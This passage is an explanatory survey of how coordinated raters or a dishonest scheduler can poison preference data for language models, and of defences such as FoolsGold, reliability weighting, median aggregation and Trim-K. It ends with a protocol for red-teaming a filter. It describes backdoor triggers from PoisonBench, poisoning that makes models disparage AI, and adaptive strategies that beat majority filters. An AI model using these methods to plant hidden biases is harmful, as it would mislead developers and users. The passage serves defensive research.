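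In one split of the data, the collector's assignment raised the share of new replies that the model flagged by 63 percentage points. In another split, with the same people and workloads, the increase was only 5 points, and the statistical evidence for it was fragile. A second language model showed the same contrast, with shifts of 37 and 2 points. The splits differ only in which conversations were used for the history, the training and the test, so the collector's effect depends heavily on the choice of conversations. The cutoff for a flag may also explain part of the contrast. In the second split, models trained on random assignments flagged nothing, so scores could rise a long way before any reply reached the cutoff.

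Random assignments can also differ from one another. In the largest DICES design, models trained on different random assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions.

The researchers then used ratings of how hazardous short road videos looked, where the collector could steer the model towards high or low ratings. On a 100-point scale, the gap between the two steered versions was 7.04 points for one image model and 9.00 for another. The researchers then fixed half of the assignments in advance by a public rule that ignored past judgments, and let the collector fill in the rest. The gaps fell by about 61% each, to 2.76 and 3.47 points, and the project still collected all 864 ratings. A rule requiring each person to judge a set number of videos of each type reduced the gap by less, and similar quotas on the DICES conversations gave no clear reduction.

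The collector's power came from knowing which people disagreed about which videos. The gap was 7.04 points when all 288 past ratings were linked to each person, and 2.31 points when only 16 were. It disappeared when the researchers kept each person's history but shuffled which videos the disagreements concerned. A developer could therefore also hide raters' past judgments from whoever assigns the tasks, although a supplier that collects the judgments will usually have them already.

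In theory, a collector can reverse a whole ranking by choosing which raters compare which answers. Suppose 27 raters judge three answers, with 15 preferring A to B, 15 preferring B to C and 15 preferring A to C. Each rater compares only one pair, and nine raters judge each pair. Liu, Guo and Conitzer prove that, for a suitably constructed group of 27, some assignment gives a majority of six to three for C over A, for C over B and for B over A. All 27 labels are honest, and the reversed order contains no cycle. A filter that kept only majority labels would remove three honest labels from each pair.

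This works only when raters are divided. If nearly all of them knew that antibiotics don't cure colds, no assignment could produce a majority for C. Of the 120 target outcomes the researchers checked on DICES, 29 were impossible. Where a change was possible and necessary, the collector had to make one to two times as many changes as an attacker who flipped labels. A dishonest scheduler may therefore have nearly as much power as someone who can edit the data, so the developer should run the draw itself or keep a record of how the supplier ran it.

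### Treating agreement as suspicious

Some defences look for accounts that agree too much, as accounts following one script do. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send back only the resulting updates. Sybils are fake participants that one attacker controls. FoolsGold calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of participants' updates, which is 1 when the updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It gives less weight to participants whose updates are unusually similar.

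The method doesn't need an estimate of the number of sybils, and it worked even when they outnumbered honest participants. It also outperformed earlier defences when attackers mixed in honest data or added noise to hide the resemblance.

A consistency filter gives raters more weight when they agree, so FoolsGold treats the same evidence in the opposite way. It can succeed against a majority because it relies on an extra assumption. As *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains, FoolsGold expects sybils' updates to be much more alike than honest ones. That is reasonable when honest participants hold different data, but honest raters who judge the same two answers ought to agree:

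| Gap between the true scores | Two honest raters agree | Two group members agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 100% |
| 2 | 79% | 100% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% |

Honest raters tend to agree on easy questions, which makes them look almost as suspicious as the group. A detector therefore has to compare raters' agreement with the level expected for a question of that difficulty, and the developer usually has to estimate the difficulty from labels that the group may have influenced.

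Shared mistakes are better evidence of coordination than agreement alone. When two answers are one point apart, two independent honest raters both pick the worse one only 7% of the time. But the developer needs trusted judgments to know which answer is worse, and honest people can share mistakes too. The contractors in Cox's article lost their jobs for using AI to do their work, and raters who consult the same AI tool will repeat its errors as consistently as accounts that follow a script.

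Reducing the weight of those raters would still make sense, because their labels aren't independent. But accusing them of an attack would be unfair, and a similarity rule could also penalize 20 pharmacists who had all learned from the same clinical guideline.

Random assignment makes this kind of detection harder. Suppose 6,400 raters judge 40,000 pairs of answers in random panels of three. Any two raters have less than a 1% chance of judging the same pair. Even a group of 12, which contains 66 combinations of two raters, would average fewer than one shared judgment in total. FoolsGold doesn't have this problem, because it compares updates to the same model rather than answers to the same question. A developer could try something similar by calculating how each rater's labels would update a reward model and comparing the directions of those updates. With 6,400 raters this takes about 20 million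 comparisons, which is manageable if the developer first reduces each update to a short list of numbers.

A group can also hide by lying rarely. If its members answer 95% of questions honestly and coordinate only on antibiotics, two of them will agree on about 63% of all pairs that are one point apart, compared with 61% for honest raters. Measuring agreement on antibiotics alone detects the group more easily. Twelve honest, independent raters who judge the same five antibiotics pairs, each with a two-point gap, will agree unanimously on all five only about once in 2,000 times. But a developer who searches through thousands of groups will find some that agree this well by luck.

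The group's best response is to imitate honest mistakes, but when the answers are one point apart, doing so raises the share of labels it needs from 32% to more than half. Checking for excess agreement can therefore force the group to control more labels, even if the check never catches anyone.

### Paying raters to agree

Some payment schemes reward the pattern that FoolsGold penalizes. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, use a rule called Correlated Agreement to pay people when nobody knows the right answers. For questions with two possible answers, the payment is usually

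1 if two people agree on the same question − 1 if their answers to two different questions match

The second part removes the reward for always giving the same answer. Someone who always picks the first option matches a partner just as often when they answer different questions as when they answer the same one, so they earn nothing on average.

The rule makes honesty the best choice for each person if everyone else is honest, but a coordinated group breaks that condition. Suppose two answers are one point apart and appear in random order. When paired, two honest raters each earn 0.11 per question on average, a liar and an honest rater each earn −0.23, and two members of the group each earn 0.5. If the developer matches raters at random, lying pays better than honesty once the group makes up more than 32% of the raters on the topic. The group also starts to win the majority at that share,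 so the payments begin to favor lying when the developer most needs to deter it.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring raters by their self-consistency and study bonuses based on the result. They argue that expert checks work poorly for preferences because honest people differ. Their model assumes that a rater either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin, and they explicitly don't assume bad intent. The method is suited to detecting careless raters, but a rater following a fixed script will repeat every answer and would probably earn the full bonus.

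### Weighting raters by their record

Developers can also keep every rater and vary how much each one counts. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a method that estimates each rater's reliability, infers the true labels, and prioritizes labels with high consensus. The method reduced inconsistency and noise in the training data. But a coordinated majority would create very high consensus, so the method would probably rate its members as reliable.

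Ignoring a liar also wastes information. If raters err independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability q is

weight = ln(q / (1 − q))

A rater who is right 88% of the time gets a weight of 2, and one who flips a coin gets 0. A rater who is right only 12% of the time gets −2, which means the developer should reverse that rater's labels and then trust them as much as the first rater's. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) argue that equal treatment and filtering both fail against systematically adversarial raters, which makes reversing their labels attractive. But the developer can't tell from the labels alone which raters deserve the negative weight, and a group with a majority could get the honest raters' labels reversed instead.

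A single weight per rater also does little to limit a rater who lies about only one topic. Suppose a rater answers 95% of questions honestly, with 73% accuracy, and lies on the other 5%, which are all about antibiotics. The rater's overall accuracy falls only to 69%, and their weight falls from 1 to 0.82.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) deals with feedback that is honest in some contexts and false in others. It proves that no way of combining the feedback can recover the truth in a context where a majority is hostile. Any rule based on consensus therefore needs an honest majority in each context or some outside information. In the paper's experiments, methods based on means and medians failed, while an algorithm that used occasional audits recovered the truth.

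Over T decisions, part of that algorithm's loss grows roughly as

√(T × c / a)

where a is the rate of audits and c measures the complexity of the rule that separates trustworthy contexts from hostile ones. Auditing four times as often halves this term. "Lie only about antibiotics" is a simple rule, so c stays small however many false labels the group submits. A group could make itself harder to learn about by lying in a complicated pattern, but its members would then find it harder to coordinate.

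### A median that discourages exaggeration

Some raters may lie to make the model reflect their own tastes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

Simply adding up preferences fails this test because a rater can gain by lying. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. A balanced style scores 0.5 on each, and a dry style scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced style wins by 1.0 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, warmth cancels out and the dry style, which the first rater prefers, wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one existing method, a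 single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

If a method is fully strategyproof, meaning that raters never gain by lying, it can in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit with k raters, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can serve most voters badly.

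The researchers therefore propose a rule that leaves a small incentive to lie. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's comparisons, with a weight for every feature, such as detail or warmth.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across raters. A rater who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating.
3. Allow for the uncertainty in each rater's weights by choosing the model that does best in the worst plausible case.

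*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2025) uses the third kind of caution against corrupted data, but without the median.

Suppose there are d features, k raters and n comparisons from each rater. Without constants, logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the features, the results are

gain from lying ≤ √(d/n)

loss in average benefit ≤ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

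The proofs assume that scores are linear in known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. More raters shrink the first part of the loss but enlarge the second. With ten times as many raters, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same. NVIDIA's 6,400 raters supplied roughly 19 to 31 judgments each, far too few to fit hundreds of weights per person.

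The guarantee against lying covers only raters who act alone, so several who plan together might still gain by lying. The median limits what a minority can do, but a group with more than half of the raters can set it to any value.

### Limiting the pull of each comparison

The remaining defences act during training. R3M, Bukharin and colleagues' method, limits the influence of labels that conflict with the learned scores, so it does little about a false preference that the model has already learned. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses a limit that doesn't depend on how well a label fits.

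Their earlier attack on DPO relied on each reversed label adding a fixed push to training. The size of that push depends on how different the two answers are and not on which one the rater chose. A developer can therefore give every pair an impact score before training, without knowing which labels are false:

impact = β × length of the difference between the two answers' features

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest impact, where K is the developer's upper limit on the number of false labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight. In the main experiment, K was 48,000, and the weights ranged from 0.09 for the highest-impact pair to almost 1 for the 48,000th.

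For N comparisons, Yang and colleagues prove that the average push on the model differs from its value on clean data by at most

clean-data bias + K × δ / (N − K)

The first part is the damage from discarding good data, which would occur even without an attack. The second is the most that surviving false labels can add. Here δ is the highest impact left after trimming. A similar bound holds for Soft-Trim-K. The result covers every choice of up to K false labels, even if the attacker knows the defence. It does not hold if there are more than K false labels, and choosing a large K to be safe discards more honest data.

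The bound doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Let S be the sum of the K highest impacts. In ordinary DPO, K false labels can change the average push by at most S/N. The general limit on Trim-K's clean-data bias is (K × δ + S)/N, which is larger. Trimming helps only if the actual bias is well below that limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

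It also describes the data as a whole. If 500 of 100,000 labels are false, the surviving attack can add only about 0.5% of δ to the average push, which looks harmless even if all 500 concern antibiotics. The researchers bound the change in the trained model by dividing by a quantity that shrinks when few comparisons test some feature, so the guarantee is weak on the small topics that a group would choose.

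The main experiment reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons from a Reddit-based dataset. The paper calls this a severe stress test. One attack chose labels at random, another chose the pairs with the highest impact, and the third used the researchers' earlier method to push the model towards a chosen target. The table gives each model's distance from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. Some versions add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

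| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| NR_DPO, which corrects for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
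| DR_DPO, which downweights labels that fit badly | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO, designed for changes in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K works very well when the attacker reverses exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it made results slightly worse. It removed 48,000 comparisons, which included only 42% of the false labels and almost 28,000 honest ones. This reduced the false share of the data from 30% to 25%, but the loss of honest high-impact comparisons outweighed the benefit.

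The penalty reduced the distance under targeted flips from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it a little further. WDPO did better still. Methods that restrain the model also move it away from the clean result when there is no attack. In tests on three datasets, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20–30% of labels were false, but with fewer false labels they could do more harm than good. A developer who expects a contamination fraction of 1% might therefore be better off without them.

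DR_DPO comes closest to a consistency filter, since it gives more weight to labels that fit the model and less to those that don't. Under the targeted attack, it was nearly four times as far from the clean model as undefended DPO. Yang and colleagues explain that once a model fits the false labels, opposing honest comparisons become harder to fit, so the method may give the poison more weight. This is some of the most direct evidence that trusting consistent labels can help an attacker. It comes from one attack on a simple model with 30% of the labels reversed, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be with less poison or in a full-sized language model. NR_DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, which is another reason to distrust tests that use only random errors.

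Trim-K treats opposing labels on the same pair alike, because the impact score ignores which answer the rater chose. Unlike a consistency filter, it therefore can't increase a group's share of the labels on a pair that both sides have judged. But it may still remove an important correction. In the earlier example, five group members judged all three antibiotics answers, and one expert compared only A and C. A and C probably differ the most, so Trim-K might remove every comparison of that pair. The expert would then have no labels left, while the group's ten labels on the other two pairs would still put C above B and B above A.

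These defences depend on different information, so one may cover a gap that another leaves:

| Defence | What the developer needs to know | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Who is qualified for each task, and that the draw is fair | Groups that dominate a specialist pool, or attackers who write their own prompts |
| Account limits and identity checks | Which accounts belong to the same person | Bribed raters and bought identities |
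| Assignments fixed by a public rule | Who judged what, and how the rest of the tasks were assigned | False labels, and some steering through the remaining tasks |
| Similarity checks such as FoolsGold | How much honest raters would agree | Groups that imitate honest mistakes |
| Weights based on consensus | That most raters on each topic are honest | A majority on one topic |
| Trust that varies by topic | The results of audits across topics | Lies on topics that the audits miss |
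| Median of raters' preferences | Enough comparisons to model each rater separately | Groups with more than half of the raters |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | An upper limit on the number of false labels | False labels on low-impact pairs, and the loss of honest corrections |

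## How should a team test its own filter against coordinated poisoning?

A team can test a filter by poisoning a copy of its own data and counting what the filter removes. Unlike in a real attack, the team will know exactly which labels are false.

The team should keep the copy isolated, choose a target preference that would do no harm if a model learned it, and never release a model trained in the test. A rule of house style makes a good target because anyone can check which answer follows it. For example, the developer's guide might require dates in the form "5 December", while the simulated group always prefers answers that write "December 5".

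### What PoisonBench covers

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) introduced *PoisonBench*, the existing benchmark for poisoned preference data. They poisoned two public datasets and trained 22 language models on them, mainly with DPO. In one kind of attack, the preferred answers in 3% of comparisons mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In the other, 5% of comparisons favor the answer that is worse on one quality, such as honesty. The benchmark covers four subjects and four qualities, for a total of eight scenarios. Every poisoned prompt ends with the trigger "What do you think?"

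For the first kind of attack, the main measure is

attack success = rate of mentions with the trigger − rate of mentions by a clean model

A second measure, stealth, tests whether the poisoned model behaves like a clean model when the trigger is absent. The clean model is trained the same way, but on unpoisoned data. Most models scored above 98% on stealth.

Average attack success ranged from under 1% to 82% across models, and larger models weren't reliably safer. Results also varied by target. Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla rose by 6 percentage points and its mentions of Trump by 86, so a team that tested only one target could badly misjudge the risk.

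Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly linearly with the share of poison. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, their fitted line gives a mention rate of about 0.3% at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. They conclude that even a little poison can change a model dramatically, but a test of this target at only 1% poison would have shown almost no effect.

The benchmark's only data filter keeps the 10% of comparisons that score highest for instruction-following. It reduced the effect of the attack on Llama-3-8b's helpfulness from 48 points to 8. Keeping so little data also means discarding at least 89% of the honest comparisons here, a loss that the benchmark doesn't count. The researchers didn't test the effect of keeping a random 10%, so part of the benefit may come from the model having fewer poisoned comparisons to learn from.

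PoisonBench also lacks most of what a team needs to test a consistency filter. As in the earlier trigger experiments, no honest label directly contradicts the attack. It has no panels of raters who could agree or disagree, and its attacker doesn't adapt to the filter. A team can use the benchmark's targets and measure of success, but has to add the honest raters itself.

### Setting up the test

The first step is to write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) recommend this in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* because ordinary testing assumes that future data will resemble past data, and an attacker can make that assumption false. For preference data, the description should include how many accounts the group has, whether its members can choose their tasks, and whether they know the filter's rule. To set the number of accounts,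 the team can estimate from its own records how many false accounts could plausibly join its smallest pool of qualified raters.

Next, the team chooses slices of the data, including at least one with many honest labels and one with few. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some subgroups of a dataset are much easier to poison than others, so a good result on one slice may not carry over to others.

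The team then plants honest corrections, which are true comparisons that at least two people have verified without relying on the raters or the filter. Many filters score raters as well as labels, so the corrections should come from ordinary accounts with normal records. A new account that submitted only corrections might look suspicious regardless of its answers. The team should keep the list of planted and false labels in a separate file that the filter can't read.

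The test needs four versions of the data:

1. No attack.
2. Independent flips, where the team reverses randomly chosen labels in the slice.
3. A coordinated group that controls the same number of labels, in whatever places the normal assignment gives it, and always lies.
4. A group with the same number of labels that knows the filter's rule and plans around it.

The team runs each version with the filter on and off. The first version shows how much harm the filter does when nobody is attacking. The other three use equal numbers of labels, so differences between them come from how the false labels fit together and where they fall.

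The filter has to learn what is normal from scratch on each poisoned version, as the filters did in Koh and colleagues' experiments. A filter that has already learned from the clean copy has information it wouldn't have in a real attack.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False labels kept | Group's labels left after filtering, divided by the number before |
| Corrections lost | Planted corrections removed or reversed, divided by the number planted |
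| Group's share after filtering | Group's labels left in the slice, divided by all labels left there |
| Reward-model error in the slice | Share of new, verified pairs on which the reward model scores the worse answer higher |
| Behavior of the trained model | How often it breaks the style rule on new prompts, minus the rate for a model trained on clean data |

The team should count reversed corrections separately, because each one adds a vote for the group. The first three measures take little compute unless the filter depends on a trained model.

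None of these measures can replace testing how the model behaves. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted PoisonBench's training procedure, using 10% poisoned pairs to make two models express negative views of AI whenever the subject came up. Both models learned to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, and the attack succeeded more often on new prompts. Both models still improved on an ordinary benchmark.

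Average accuracy can hide a failure in the same way. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says that poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard measures, while targeted poisoning changes only a small set of results. If a slice makes up 5% of the test set and the reward model's accuracy on it falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only three points. For a 1% slice, it falls by 0.6 points.

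Accuracy can be even more misleading if the test labels come from the same raters as the training labels. The group's false labels will then be in the test set too, and a reward model that reproduces them will score higher. *TPO* (2026), which flips 10% to 40% of training labels, avoids this by keeping its test data clean. But it measures robustness to those flips only by average accuracy, so it can't show whether the damage is concentrated in one topic.

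### A worked example

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 comparisons and the slice contains 500 of them, made up of 100 pairs of answers with five labels each. One label on each pair is a planted correction, and the other 400 labels come from ordinary raters or the group. The team raises the group's share of the slice from 0 to 60% in steps of ten points. Even at 60%, the group's 300 labels are only 3% of the dataset.

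Suppose also that honest raters follow the style guide 88% of the time, and that the filter keeps only the labels that match the majority on each pair. The expected results can then be calculated:

| Group's share of the slice | Corrections lost, independent flips | Corrections lost, coordinated group | Corrections lost, group that knows the rule | Share after filtering, coordinated group | Share after filtering, group that knows the rule |
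|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 4% | 17% | 2% | 12% |
| 20% | 9% | 12% | 34% | 7% | 25% |
| 30% | 19% | 24% | 50% | 18% | 39% |
| 40% | 31% | 41% | 67% | 35% | 56% |
| 50% | 47% | 60% | 83% | 56% | 75% |
| 60% | 63% | 79% | 100% | 77% | 96% |

The filter removes a planted label when at least three of the other four labels on its pair are wrong. With a 20% share, the coordinated group supplies a quarter of the 400 other labels. Each of the 400 is then wrong with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12, or 34%, and the chance that at least three of four are wrong is 12%. A planted label counts as a correction only when most of the other labels on its pair are wrong, which is why the filter removes so few planted labels when there is no attack.

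The group that knows the rule does better because it wastes fewer labels. Three labels are enough to win a pair, so the group puts exactly three on each pair it attacks. This assumes that raters can choose their own tasks. With 100 labels, the group wins 33 pairs.

A filter begins to favor the group when the group's share is larger after filtering than before. For the coordinated group in random places, this happens at about 45%. For the group that knows the rule, it happens as soon as the group captures a pair, because the filter keeps all three of the group's labels on that pair and discards some honest labels elsewhere.

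A filter can favor the group and still improve the data, because it also removes honest mistakes. When the group that knows the rule has 10% of the slice, filtering reduces the total share of wrong labels from 18% to 12%. The filter increases that share only when the group has more than about 22% of the slice. A team should look for both the group share at which the filter starts to favor the group and the share at which it starts to make the data worse.

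### How certain the results are

Real filters are usually too complicated for this kind of calculation, so the team has to count how many of the planted corrections the filter removes. If it removes 70 of the 100, the 95% interval for the true removal rate is about 60% to 78% by the Wilson method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the usual textbook interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That interval also shrinks to zero width when a filter removes none of the corrections, even though the true rate may be above zero. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 runs up to about 4%.

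An interval of 60% to 78% is narrow enough to show that the filter has a serious problem. But a test with 100 corrections can't distinguish a filter that loses 5% of them from one that loses 10%, because the intervals for those two rates overlap.

The calculation also assumes that the filter's decisions on the 100 corrections are independent. If the corrections come in 20 clusters of five similar pairs, and decisions within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 corrections carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 53% to 83%. Spreading the corrections across many prompts avoids much of this widening.

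The team should compare the filter on and off using the same pairs and prompts. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends paired comparisons because they cancel out noise that both versions share. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests directly on an AI judge's scores, which can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. The style rule doesn't need a judge because a short program can count date formats.

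Locating a threshold takes two rounds of testing. The first uses steps of ten points. The second uses smaller steps around where the filter seems to start favoring the group's labels over honest ones, with several random placements of the group's labels at each step. Plotting the results gives what *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls a security evaluation curve, which shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses as the attack grows.

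The full design has 19 datasets, one without an attack and six shares for each of three attacks. Training one reward model per dataset with the filter on and another with it off takes 38 models, and a single model for each case may not be enough. In Wenbin Wu's experiments with random flips, comparing one corrupted model with one clean model reliably detected corruption only when at least 20% of labels were flipped. The team can save money by running the filter on all 19 datasets first, then training several models only near the thresholds and at the group share it considers most plausible.

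### Why the attack has to adapt

When a coordinated group starts with 20% of the slice, the filter in the example cuts the ordinary group to 7% but lets the group that knows the rule grow to 25%. A team that ran only the first three versions of the test would have approved the filter.

Researchers have made this mistake repeatedly with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model after training. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, report that others quickly showed most proposed defences to be ineffective. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks designed for each of 13 published defences, and NIST reports that these attacks got past all 13. Poisoning training data is a different problem, but Koh and colleagues also found that filters that stopped older attacks failed against new ones.

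*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the team changes the filter, the old attack is no longer adaptive and the team has to design another. Ideally, the attack should be designed by people who didn't build the filter.

The team should design its simulated attack around what the filter trusts. If the filter trusts majorities, the simulated group should concentrate its labels. If it looks for cycles, the group should follow one complete ranking, and if it looks for excess agreement, the group should imitate honest mistakes. Simpler attacks that ignore the filter are still worth running. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report on hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot, describes such attacks as a valuable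 baseline, but not as evidence that a defence would stop a resourceful attacker.

Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a few secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract. By that standard, a team should assume the attacker knows its majority rule. It can still keep secret which pairs it will audit next month, as long as it draws new pairs for each audit.

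They also recommend checking that the attack itself works, because a weak attack could make the filter look strong. The attack should grow stronger as the group gets more labels, and with the filter off, it should eventually succeed. If a group with 60% of the labels in the slice can't change the reward model without a filter, the team should raise its share until it can.

### Common mistakes

The team should adjust the filter on some targets and slices and save others for a single final test. The easiest mistake is to adjust the filter until it stops the test attack and then report that result, because the filter may have learned to recognize only one style rule or one set of accounts.

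Test poison can also contain an accidental clue. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, studied filters for false documents planted where a chatbot looks up information. Of 21 published evaluations, at least eight used poison that contained the target question word for word. When the researchers deleted that question from the planted documents, the share of those documents that one filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. In preference data, the clue might be that all the false labels come from new accounts or arrive on the same day.

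A filter can rank labels well and still make bad decisions at the cutoff a team uses. In another test, Kumar and Sahaym padded poison to a normal length to disguise it. Their own detector still gave a poisoned document a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 95% of the time, but it missed 99% of the poison at the cutoff chosen for use. They also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations didn't report how much clean data the filter wrongly removed at the cutoff in use. A team should therefore report how many false labels its filter keeps and how many corrections it removes at the cutoff it will use.

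### Keep, change or drop the filter

The team should set its criteria before it sees the results, starting from the largest group share it considers plausible, for example 30%.

If the developer assigns tasks at random, the majority filter is worth keeping at that share. It reduces the group's labels from 30% to 18% of the slice, and wrong labels of every kind from 36% to 22%. It also discards about a quarter of the planted corrections, so the team should send labels that conflict with the majority to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

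The same filter needs to change if raters can choose their tasks. The group's share of the slice grows from 30% to 39%, wrong labels rise from 36% to 41%, and half the corrections disappear. Assigning tasks at random would fix most of this. Where that isn't possible, the team could hold contested pairs out of training until someone audits them.

The team should drop the filter if no practical change makes the error in the slice lower than it is with the filter off. It should also consider dropping a filter that makes the model worse when there is no attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a loss in performance may be unacceptable when an attack is unlikely and its consequences are mild, as they would be for date formats but not for medical advice.

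A filter's performance can differ between slices of the data. It might work well on general questions with five labels per pair and fail on a specialist topic with two. The team can then leave it on for the general questions and focus its audits on the specialist topic.
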